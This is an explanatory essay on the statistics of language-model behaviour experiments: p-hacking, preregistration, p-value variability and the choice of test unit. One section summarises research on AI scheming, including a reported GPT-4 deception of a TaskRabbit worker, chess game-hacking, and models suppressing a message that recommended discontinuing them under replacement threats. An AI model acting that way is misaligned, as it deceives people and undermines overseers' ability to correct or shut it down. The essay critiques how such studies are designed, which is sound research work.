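Suppose a researcher expects an added instruction to make a model more cautious. Refusals barely change but hedges rise, so the researcher decides that hedging is the natural sign of caution and tests only the hedges. If refusals had risen instead, they would have seemed the natural sign. The researcher therefore always tests the count with the larger difference, which also has the smaller p-value if the two counts are equally noisy. If the counts are also independent, the false-positive rate at a 5% threshold is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had run both tests and reported the smaller p-value.

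Gelman and Loken write a test fixed in advance as $T(y;\phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ stands for all the choices about measures, exclusions and analysis. When the researcher makes those choices after seeing the data, the test becomes $T(y;\phi(y))$. The choice of test is then part of the procedure, so it matters what the researcher would have done with different data, but the usual formula for the p-value ignores this.

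Gelman and Loken discuss a study linking men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the reported effect became significant after the researchers dropped two questionnaire items that fitted poorly with the rest. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may have been sensible, but the researchers made it in response to the data, just as someone might remove "may" from a list of hedging words after seeing the counts.

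They add that such choices matter much less when the real difference is large and the measurements are precise. If an instruction raises refusals from 2 in 50 to 45 in 50, choosing among ten counts can't explain the result, but most disputed differences are smaller, closer to 7 against 14.

Readers can't easily undo the effect of these choices afterwards. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which Breznau and colleagues classified the choices that independent research teams made in their analyses. The elements they identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

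### Outcome switching in medicine

Medical researchers register the outcomes of clinical trials in advance, so outsiders can check how often the published outcomes differ from the registered ones. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and accepted any change that the paper disclosed. The trials had registered 97 primary outcomes, and the papers correctly reported 74 of them (76%) as primary. The papers reported 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without disclosing that they were new. Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a correction.

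Undisclosed changes aren't necessarily attempts to find a better result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2009 study in which 46 of 147 adequately registered trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 19 of the 23 discrepancies that could be assessed favoured statistically significant results. In another group of trials, the figure was 54 of 82. A 2015 review cited by Goldacre and colleagues found that switching favoured significant outcomes in only half of the trials, though its authors thought this was probably an underestimate. The share is uncertain, partly because outsiders often can't see results for outcomes that researchers dropped.

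Prieto and colleagues also describe a case much like choosing a counting rule, in which researchers reanalysed one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 if they are the same, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. The p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. Someone could therefore have picked a definition that gave a convenient result, though the reanalysis doesn't show that the original researchers did so.

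### Cheap reruns and many settings

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that behavioural experiments on language models are unusually vulnerable to researchers choosing what to report after seeing the results, because the experiments are cheap to run and allow many defensible choices. Trying another version may take only a few seconds and a few cents, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit and pay more people. Standard benchmarks are also cheap to run, but their fixed questions and scoring leave researchers fewer choices.

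Five wordings of an instruction, four counting rules and two token budgets can be combined into 40 versions of a study. If the 40 results were independent and each was tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87%. The real figure would be lower because the results overlap. A published paper may report one version without mentioning the other 39.

Vaccaro tested 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in model family, prompt, question and treatment of outliers, among other things. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reversed anchoring. They could also have reported the same effect in three different models and called it robust.

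Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between models and prompts, which more runs would not remove. Reporting only the favourable versions would then mislead readers about how general the effect is, even if every published result could be repeated.

### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. With a released model, a researcher can run the experiment in private as often as they like and then register the version that worked. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers develop their prompts, settings and analysis on current models, then register these together with a rule for which future models qualify. The researchers then run the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model released after registration. The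 rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Public chatbots were not yet widely available, so the researchers assumed that none of the reviews were AI-written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in 49 pairs, so if models chose it clearly more often than that, the results would falsely suggest that a diet programme had worked.

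The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, varying the wording, leading hints, worked examples, sampling settings and number of items per prompt. They counted a configuration as a successful "hack" if the model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Each time a configuration succeeded, they checked whether it also succeeded on the next model released. It failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the review task (73.9%, 95% interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and in 32 of 44 on the diary task (72.7%, interval 58.2% to 83.7%).

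They also followed their protocol. They registered the study on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20, which came out six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the model released just before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

The full results provide a baseline for the headline rates. On the diary task, 44 of 184 usable results (24%) reached the 53% threshold. Configurations that had reached it on one model reached it on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often than other configurations, so most of these hacks were probably luck. A one-sided test at the 5% level would have required 59%, and only 2 of the 184 results reached that. On the review task, 12% of usable results reached the threshold but 26% of hacks carried over to the next model, so some configurations probably pushed successive models in the same direction. The protocol appears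 to remove nearly all the advantage from lucky draws, but less of any bias that successive models share.

The protocol also worked fairly well against deliberate attempts to beat it. When a simulated researcher registered the configuration with the highest score on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of the hacks failed. Within a single provider's models, at least half failed, though some of these figures come from very few cases. Thomas and colleagues also created real effects by resampling the diaries, and found that the next model detected them about as often as a repeat with the same model.

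A researcher who waits for a newer model without registering anything is still free to search again, and at least one configuration succeeded on four of the six models released after the registration. The delay is short in either case. For someone registering on a random day during the period studied, the median wait for the next model was 10.3 days. The protocol is less useful for questions about one particular model. A developer who wants to know whether an instruction makes its current model refuse more often can't find out by testing the next one.

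### Striking examples and rare behaviour

Selection is most extreme when the evidence is a single output. If a model shows a behaviour once in every 1,000 outputs, someone who reads 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one example. Readers can't tell from the example whether the search covered 10 outputs or 10,000.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticise work on AI scheming for relying too heavily on such examples. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers or users didn't intend. The researchers compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had established how often such apt combinations would arise by chance. The psychologist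 Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in accounts of GPT-4 deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. These accounts often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The critics also object to studies without a suitable control condition. One study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although the model might simply have played badly.

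One example can show that a dangerous behaviour is possible, and Summerfield and colleagues agree that examples are useful for drawing attention to risks. But one example can't show how often the behaviour occurs or what makes it more likely, so they ask researchers to report its frequency and include controls. They also suggest preregistration.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) set out to meet these standards in *Propensity Inference*, a preregistered study from the same institute. They varied 12 features of a model's situation, such as a threat to replace it or an instruction to consult humans. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments and counted unsanctioned actions, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

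Their first versions typically produced no such actions, so they changed the environments until some appeared. This creates a risk of "circular analysis", in which researchers use the same lucky results to design a test and to draw conclusions from it. Suppose they write 20 versions of a scenario that includes a threat, and the true rate of the behaviour is 5% in all of them. They collect 50 outputs from each and keep the version with the highest count, which will average 5.7. They then remove the threat from that version and collect 50 more outputs, which will contain 2.5 cases on average. The average count falls by more than half even though the threat made no difference.

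Collecting new outputs with the threat still in place would reveal this mistake. New outputs wouldn't help if the scenario really does produce the behaviour, but only with that exact combination of details, because removing almost any detail, threat or not, might then lower the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their changes on random combinations of the 12 features, and aimed for changes that raised the average rate across those combinations. They also picked the models for these tests at random, to avoid tuning the environments to one model.

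These measures make comparisons between the features fairer. The environments are still not typical of ordinary use, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers designed them to produce unsanctioned actions.

### What a plan can and can't fix

Preregistration can't turn a poor measure into a good one. A count of unexpected chess moves would still have included both cheating and bad play, even if a researcher had registered it in advance. But preregistration does make it harder for researchers to pick a measure because of its result.

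Choosing the primary metric in advance can't make up for the lack of a theory. In *Propensity Inference*, features that would matter to a model pursuing its own goals, such as threats and conflicting goals, explained about as much of the behaviour as the other features. The UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, concludes that earlier one-off cases were partly signs of genuine misalignment. *Propensity Inference* is more cautious, and reports no direct evidence on the deeper questions about how models make decisions. This caution is justified, because a model may have harmless reasons for acting differently when goals conflict, such as wanting to ask the user for clarification.

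Preregistration still lets researchers explore anything they like, provided they label unplanned analyses as exploratory. Because reruns are cheap, someone who notices the most striking of ten counts can register that count, generate new outputs and test it alone, with a false-positive rate of 5%. However, a researcher who realises halfway through that another metric would have been better must report the original one, or disclose and justify the change.

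Any single registered version of a study is also somewhat arbitrary. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register a range of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining their results, and report all the results.

Vaccaro also argues that low costs make preregistration more necessary, whereas Horton and colleagues (2023) saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Horton and colleagues are partly right, since anyone can repeat such an experiment, and a result that came from lucky draws will probably disappear when they do. But if the researcher tried prompts and counting rules until one combination reliably gave the desired answer, repeating that combination will give the same answer.

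A researcher can still run a private pilot and register only what worked. In Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers state how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. They can lie, but a written record makes lying riskier. An undisclosed pilot also does less harm if the researcher collects new outputs after registering, because the luck of the pilot's draws doesn't carry over. But with a fixed seed, or at temperature 0 on a server that repeats its outputs exactly, the registered run will reproduce the pilot.

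## Can a p-value be the primary metric, and what must be fixed with it?

Researchers can use a p-value to decide a study's main question, provided they fix beforehand which outcome it tests and how they will calculate it. The p-value is no more stable between runs than the counts it comes from, but using it lets researchers set the false-alarm rate of the decision before they see any results.

### What a p-value means

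A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference and the test's other assumptions held. Because it is calculated by assuming no difference, it can't be the probability that there is none.

Suppose a team tests 100 added instructions, of which 10 really change how often a model refuses. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, so it detects a real effect of the expected size 80% of the time. On average, the team will detect 8 of the 10 real effects and get 4.5 false alarms from the other 90 instructions. So 36% of the significant results are false alarms, although all of them have p-values below 0.05. If 50 of the 100 instructions had real effects, the share of false alarms would be 6%.

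*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. Misreadings were common in every group, even among people with extensive statistical training. Many took the p-value to be the probability that a hypothesis is true. Another common mistake was treating 1 minus the p-value as the probability that a repeat of the study would succeed.

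### P-values vary between runs too

If a design has 80% power at the 5% level and its test statistic is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, the statistic must average 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the extra 0.84 puts the statistic above that threshold in 80% of repeats. The middle 80% of repeats give statistics within 1.28 of the average, between 1.52 and 4.08, and p-values from about 0.13 to just under 0.00005.

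When an experiment is repeated unchanged, the middle 80% of its p-values cover a nearly 3,000-fold range. One repeat in five gives a p-value above 0.05, and in 32% of pairs of repeats, one result is significant and the other is not. When there is no real effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from the steps that small counts cause. A value between 0.02 and 0.03 is then as likely as one between 0.92 and 0.93.

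Researchers often expect a repeat of a study to give a p-value as small as the original, according to *Bayesian prediction intervals for assessing P-value variability in prospective replication studies*. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* (2017) warns that a p-value doesn't show how replicable a result is. If a study gets a p-value of exactly 0.05 and the true effect equals the observed one, a repeat has only a 50% chance of reaching significance.

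One reason to use a p-value is to limit how often researchers conclude that there is a difference when there isn't one. Lytsy and colleagues describe two ideas that researchers later merged. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of the evidence in a single experiment. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule in which the researcher sets a threshold in advance and concludes that there is a difference only when the p-value falls below it. Over many studies with no real effect, a researcher who follows this rule with a threshold of 0.05 will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

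A p-value chosen as the primary metric is used in a Neyman–Pearson test, which rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance. The p-value may be 0.13 in one run and 0.001 in the next, but the test's false-alarm rate holds as long as the researcher follows the procedure.

### Fifteen prompts that differ

In a new version of the invented evaluation, the researcher tests an added instruction on the same 50 prompts and generates one output per prompt in each condition:

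| | Behaviour with the instruction | No behaviour with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour without it | 4 | 3 |
| No behaviour without it | 12 | 31 |

The count is 7 without the instruction and 16 with it. On 35 prompts the result was the same in both conditions, so they don't show a difference between the conditions. On the other 15, the behaviour appeared only with the instruction for 12 prompts and only without it for 3.

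If the instruction has no effect, each of these 15 prompts was equally likely to differ in either direction. The exact McNemar test therefore applies the earlier coin-tossing calculation to them:

$$2 \times \frac{1}{2^{15}}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{15}{k} = \frac{2 \times 576}{32{,}768} \approx 0.035$$

With a threshold of 0.05 fixed in advance, the researcher concludes that the instruction increases the behaviour. If the same 15 prompts differ in a rerun but two of the 12 reverse direction, the split becomes 10 to 5, the counts become 9 and 14, and the p-value rises to 0.30. Even if those two prompts only stopped differing, the split would be 10 to 3 and the p-value 0.09.

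The conclusion depends on two prompts because so few prompts differ between the conditions. With five or fewer differing prompts, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, since even a 5 to 0 split gives 0.0625. If a behaviour is rare in both conditions, 50 prompts may be too few for any result to be significant.

With thousands of prompts, the same test can detect very small changes. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided version to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it less accurate. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 25,282 benchmark questions. When they stored its intermediate results in a less precise number format, 1,241 right answers became wrong and 1,042 wrong answers became right. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but the p-value was 0.00002. Another low-precision version changed nearly as many answers, but the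 p-value was 0.60 because the losses and gains almost balanced, at 1,095 and 1,106.

### Matching the test to the question

A researcher who samples several outputs per prompt needs one test to draw conclusions about the 50 prompts used and a different test to generalise to similar prompts.

Suppose there are ten outputs per prompt in each condition. For a conclusion about these prompts, a program can mix the 20 outputs for each prompt, randomly label ten of them "with the instruction", and recalculate the difference between the two totals. If the instruction has no effect on any of the prompts, the real labels are no different from a random set. The program repeats the shuffle $B$ times and counts the number of times, $b$, that the difference is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is then

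$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

*Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for a less common type of language model, uses this formula and notes that the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$. With $B = 999$ shuffles, the minimum is 0.001.

To draw a conclusion about prompts similar to those tested, the researcher reduces each prompt to a single number, the difference between its rates in the two conditions. The program then randomly flips the signs of these differences and recalculates their average. Extra outputs per prompt make each difference more precise, but the sample size remains the number of prompts.

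The p-value for an effect on the prompts tested can be much smaller than the p-value for an effect on similar prompts in general. Suppose there are four prompts, with 50 outputs each per condition, and the instruction raises the behaviour from 10 outputs to 30 on every prompt. Shuffling the outputs between conditions within each prompt gives a tiny p-value, so the instruction clearly works on these four prompts. To test whether it works on similar prompts, a sign-flip test flips the signs of the four per-prompt differences. There are 16 combinations of signs, and two are as extreme as the real result, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. This test needs at least six prompts to get below 0.05, however many outputs each has.

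When each prompt has one output per condition, swapping its condition labels is the same as flipping the sign of its difference. The McNemar p-value of 0.035 therefore applies to either question, as long as the prompts are an independent sample of the wider population.

Related prompts aren't independent, so the program has to flip their signs together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software for deployment, has 14 families of related tasks. Its test flips the sign of a whole family at once, which gives 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, combinations. In the comparison of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, only 24 combinations gave a result at least as extreme as the real one (p = 0.0015). The number was 9,728 when Gemini 3.6 Flash was compared with Claude Sonnet 5 (p = 0.59).

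The choice of unit can change a published conclusion. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares ways to select varied answers from pools of generated ones. One analysis averaged over the pools and treated each question as a unit, to test whether a difference would hold for other questions. Another averaged over the questions and treated each pool as a unit, to test whether it would hold for new pools on the same questions. In one comparison, two versions of the paper's new method differed significantly from a standard method when the pools were the units, but neither did when the questions were. The paper had made the analysis by question primary, which is the right choice for a claim about the method in general.

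### Counting the same evidence many times

Treating every event or output as independent can make p-values far too small. In Renor's test of a coding agent, loops on two tasks accounted for 879 repeated calls, all with the reminder. If those calls were independent coin tosses, the chance of all 879 landing on the same side would be about 10<sup>−264</sup>. Counting by task instead gives a split of 2 to 0 and a p-value of 0.5.

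Reruns create a similar problem. Suppose a researcher gets the 10 to 5 split, with its p-value of 0.30, using greedy decoding on a server that reproduces its outputs exactly. Three more runs will give the same split. If the researcher pools the four runs as if they were independent, the split becomes 40 to 20 and the p-value falls to 0.013. As Kübler and colleagues point out, adding more copies could make the p-value arbitrarily small. They recommend averaging each prompt's results across runs before testing.

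Prompts from a common source can be nearly as redundant. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems that come in many variants of each template, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each set contained one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it contained ten problems from each of ten templates. Error margins that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases. The 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 51% with ten.

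As with repeated runs of one problem, a correlation of $\rho$ within groups of $m$ prompts multiplies the variance of the average by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, known as the design effect. In a pilot with other questions, Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.66 for groups of ten. The 100 problems therefore gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. When Qiu widened the intervals to allow for the correlation, they contained the true score at least 93% of the time.

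The pilot was necessary because an evaluation with very few sources can't show how much sources differ. Qiu also drew coding tasks from a single software repository and tried to measure the uncertainty by resampling repositories. Because there was only one repository to resample, the intervals never contained the true score.

### What the plan has to fix

A p-value controls false alarms only if the data couldn't have influenced any of the choices behind it. A plan for the instruction study might fix them like this:

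| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Number of outputs that refuse the request |
| Counting rule | Named judge model, prompt and version; a score of 30 or more counts as a refusal |
| Unit of analysis | The prompt, with rewordings of one request as a single unit |
| Test | Sign-flip test on the average difference per unit, 9,999 random flips |
| Direction | Two-sided |
| Threshold | 0.05 |
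| Exclusions | Only server errors, after three retries; drop the prompt from both conditions |
| Truncated outputs | Count as refusals only if the refusal comes before the cut |
| Number of runs | Five per condition, alternating between conditions |
| Deciding result | One test on the average of all five runs |
| Stopping rule | Stop after five runs, whatever the results |

An exclusion rule that looks harmless can determine the result. Suppose three of the 12 prompts that favoured the instruction have a truncated output in one condition. Dropping those prompts changes the split from 12–3 to 9–3 and raises the p-value from 0.035 to 0.15.

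The direction of the test matters because a one-sided test halves the p-value when the difference goes the expected way. Kübler and colleagues could justify a one-sided test because they only wanted to know whether accuracy had fallen. Picking the direction after seeing the data raises the false-alarm rate from the nominal 5% to 10%.

Several valid tests may also be available for the same outcome. Kübler and colleagues combined results from six benchmarks in three ways. For one low-precision version of Llama 3.1 8B, pooling all the questions gave a p-value of 0.21, a test focused on the benchmark with the clearest drop gave 0.014, and a method that combines the p-values from each benchmark gave 0.013. They report all three and flag a model if any is below 0.05, noting that this rule's false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

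*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits Sarkar's own study and reports several unrecorded choices. The study asked eight models to break prompts into a list of labelled parts, or nodes, and measured how often repeated runs gave the same list. Sarkar had tested some prompts in more than one batch of runs. Depending on whether the analysis preferred the earliest batch or the one with the larger budget, the share of model-prompt pairs with perfectly repeatable nodes was 20.5% or 27.6%. Both rules were reasonable, but Sarkar hadn't recorded which one the study used.

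An exclusion in the same study may have produced a false finding. The software cut off any answer that took more than 60 seconds and logged it as a connection failure. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that models from two developers were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew that claim because the time limit was the most likely explanation, although this could not be tested because the models were no longer available.

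### Which of several runs decides

When there are several runs, "significant" needs a definition. Suppose a researcher runs both conditions three times on the same prompts, and a single run has 80% power. The rule for combining the three runs determines both error rates:

| Rule for concluding that there is a difference | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The first run is significant | 5% | 80% |
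| Any run is significant | 14% | 99% |
| At least two runs are significant | 0.7% | 90% |
| All three runs are significant | 0.01% | 51% |
| One test on all three runs together is significant | 5% | 99.8% |

These figures assume independent runs and a normal test statistic, and they apply to conclusions about these prompts. Requiring all three runs to succeed misses a real effect about half the time, whereas a single test on the combined results almost never misses it and keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%.

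### Choosing the number of runs

Researchers can plan the number of runs from an A/A comparison. Suppose that two runs without the instruction give different results on 12 of the 50 prompts. As before, this puts the variance of the difference between two totals at about 12. With $R$ runs per condition, the variance of the difference between the average counts is $12/R$. For 80% power at the 5% level, the smallest difference worth detecting, $\Delta$, has to be 2.80 standard deviations:

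$$\Delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{12}{R}} \quad\text{so}\quad R = \frac{7.85 \times 12}{\Delta^2}$$

The researcher needs 2 runs per condition to detect an average difference of 7 outputs, and 11 runs per condition to detect a difference of 3. The variance estimate of 12 is rough, however. If the true variance is 18, detecting a difference of 3 takes 16 runs per condition, so it makes sense to do more than one A/A comparison or to plan for slightly more noise than a single comparison shows.

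Without a power calculation, researchers can easily run a study that will probably miss a real effect. For example, an instruction might double the rate of a behaviour from 14% to 28%, with 30% of prompts giving different results in the two conditions. With 50 prompts and one output per prompt in each condition, the exact McNemar test would detect this effect only about 35% of the time.

For prompts like these, the calculation also has to include how much the instruction's effect varies from prompt to prompt, because extra runs don't reduce that variation. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to 7.5. By the same formula, an unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 6.6.

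A/A comparisons can also check the test itself. Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice at temperature 0, and 331 of 25,282 answers changed between right and wrong. Of these, 163 got worse and 168 got better, giving a p-value of 0.63, as expected when nothing has changed. But one such result is weak evidence that a test is valid. The Poisson test that ignored bursts had a false-alarm rate of 37%, so it would pass a single A/A comparison 63% of the time. In 20 independent comparisons, it would produce about seven false alarms, compared with one for a valid test at the 5% level.

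Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose results never change. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions still contained 86% of the changes caused by one low-precision version of the model and 89% of those caused by another. This shortcut is risky for behavioural counts, because a new instruction may well cause the model to refuse prompts it never refused before, and a researcher who had dropped those prompts would miss the effect.

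### Comparing an average with itself

Many researchers choose the number of runs less formally, by continuing until the average seems to settle. Sarkar's audit found a serious flaw in one such rule. The original analysis looked for the smallest number of runs after which the running average stayed close to the long-run average, which was the average of all two to five runs in the series. At the last run the two averages were identical, so every series passed. This accounted for 48 of the 98 passes.

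The problem starts before the last run, because the running average and the final average share most of their data. If $m_R$ is the average of $R$ runs and $x_R$ is the latest result, then

$$m_R - m_{R-1} = \frac{x_R - m_{R-1}}{R}$$

If four runs average 10 and the fifth gives 15, the average rises by only 1, although the fifth count is 50% higher than the old average. Each new run has less influence on the average than the one before, so the average will appear to settle even if the counts stay just as variable.

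The documentation also described the rule's tolerance as relative to the average, but the program used an absolute tolerance of 0.05 nodes. Excluding series that passed only at the last run, 50 of the 98 series settled under the absolute tolerance and 80 under a relative tolerance of 5%.

Sarkar's minimum fix is to classify a series that passes only at the last run as not yet settled. It is better to avoid the comparison altogether, either by fixing the number of runs with a power calculation or by continuing until the confidence interval is narrower than a width chosen in advance. Stopping when the interval is narrow enough gives a researcher much less opportunity to favour one result than stopping when the p-value is low enough.

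### The case for an effect size

Many statisticians would prefer researchers to base their conclusions on an estimate of the effect and its uncertainty. In the invented study, the instruction increased the behaviour by 9 outputs in 50, or 18 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 4 to 32 points for prompts like these. In the rerun, the increase was 10 points, with an interval from −5 to 25. The intervals overlap so much that the two estimates are clearly compatible, even though the p-values of 0.035 and 0.30 make the runs look contradictory.

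A researcher can also use an interval to show that nothing important changed. A p-value of 0.30 doesn't show this, since an increase of 25 points is still plausible. If changes of less than 5 points don't matter, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and 5 points. If 30% of prompts gave different results in the two conditions, this would take about 460 prompts, even with an observed difference of exactly zero.

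In 2016 the American Statistical Association issued a statement on p-values. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, introduce it with the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach the 0.05 threshold because journals use it, and people use it because colleges taught it to them. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the statement's six principles, including that a p-value doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect, and that scientific conclusions shouldn't depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The statement also calls for full reporting and says that p-values can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified model.

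A follow-up editorial in 2019 went further and encouraged researchers to stop treating p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as categorically different. Stang and Rothman (2024), in *Authors' Reply*, acknowledge that this editorial was not an official statement of the association. Defenders of significance tests think the reformers are blaming the tests for their misuse. *Statistical significance and its critics* argues that researchers haven't tested a claim if they can't specify any outcome that would fail to count as evidence for it.

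That argument supports fixing a rule in advance, but the rule doesn't have to use a p-value. A researcher can make the difference in rates the primary metric and plan to conclude that the behaviour increased only if the whole 95% interval is above zero. If the interval and test use matching methods, this gives the same decisions and false-alarm rate as a test at the 5% level. The difference also shows how large the effect is, and the researcher can replace zero with the smallest increase that matters. This is the better choice for most behavioural counts. A p-value alone is enough when the only question is whether something changed, such as whether a software update affected a model's behaviour.

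Researchers can report both a p-value and an interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, reports an interval with every paired test. Lytsy and colleagues found that presenting intervals instead of p-values reduced some errors of interpretation, but error rates remained high. The 95% in a 95% interval describes how often the method produces intervals that contain the true value over many repetitions, but readers often think it is the chance that a particular interval does.

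### Small samples and Bayesian methods

The usual interval formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. With few prompts, the formula can fail badly. If none of 50 outputs shows a behaviour, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the behaviour were certain never to occur. The Wilson interval, an alternative for proportions, runs from 0% to about 7%.

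Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested methods for computing confidence intervals on simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) also did poorly in small samples. The Wilson interval did well, as did Bayesian methods, which update a prior distribution of plausible values with the data.

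The simulations favoured the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true success rates usually came from the same prior that the analysis assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors, and the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones. Their main criticism doesn't apply to the exact McNemar test, which doesn't use the normal approximation.

Bayesian methods can also give the probability that a hypothesis is true, which most people wrongly take a p-value to be. Suppose that before seeing the data, the researcher considers every value equally plausible for the share of differing prompts that favour the instruction. The probability that this share is above one half is then 98.9% after the 12 to 3 split and 89% after the 10 to 5 split. These probabilities are easier to interpret than the corresponding p-values of 0.035 and 0.30, but they also change from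 run to run.

Posterior probabilities also depend on the prior. With a uniform prior, the 12 to 3 split gives a probability of 98.9%. A sceptical researcher might start with a prior equivalent to having already seen 18 differing prompts split evenly, which would lower the probability to 94%. If the preset threshold were 97.5%, the researcher with the uniform prior would report an effect and the sceptic would not. Bowyer and colleagues use broad, uniform priors so that the data determine the result, and they acknowledge that informative priors are controversial.

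A Bayesian analysis needs the same plan as a p-value, plus a prior chosen in advance. The plan must still fix the stopping rule, because a researcher with a uniform prior who keeps adding prompts until the posterior probability passes 97.5% will report effects that don't exist far more often than one who stops at a planned number.

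## How should secondary counts that vary between runs be reported?

A secondary count doesn't decide a study's main conclusion, so it can vary a lot between runs without invalidating the study, as long as readers can see the variation. For each secondary count, researchers should report the result of every run, the amount of text examined, and an uncertainty interval with the assumptions used to calculate it. They should also say whether they planned the count in advance or noticed it afterwards.

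### Every run, with its denominators

Suppose the researcher in the invented study makes refusals the primary metric and also counts outputs that end with a disclaimer. Five runs without the added instruction give these results:

| Run | Outputs ending with a disclaimer | Outputs | Truncated outputs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 50 | 4 | 61,200 |
| 2 | 14 | 50 | 1 | 58,900 |
| 3 | 9 | 50 | 2 | 60,400 |
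| 4 | 11 | 50 | 2 | 59,700 |
| 5 | 9 | 50 | 3 | 61,800 |

The average is 10. A researcher who reported only the latest run would give 9, and one who reported the most striking run would give 14.

The other columns let readers check possible explanations. An output that hits its token budget can't end with a disclaimer, and run 1 had more truncated outputs than run 2. But even if all four truncated outputs in run 1 had ended with a disclaimer, its count would have been only 11, so truncation can't explain the whole gap between the runs.

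The table should also list failed and discarded runs, with the reason for each. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents break ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target. It has 40 scenarios in two versions each, so each model should have made 80 attempts. Technical errors left Llama 4 Maverick with 74 valid attempts, and it broke the rules in 12 of them (16.2%). If it had also broken them in the six lost attempts, its rate would have been 22.5%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 21.2% instead of well below it. Readers can work this out only because the paper gives the number of valid attempts for every model.

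The service that runs the model can also affect its scores. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, ran 100 questions about compass directions 90 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). They recommend recording the service, model version, settings, number of repeats and date.

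### The spread between runs

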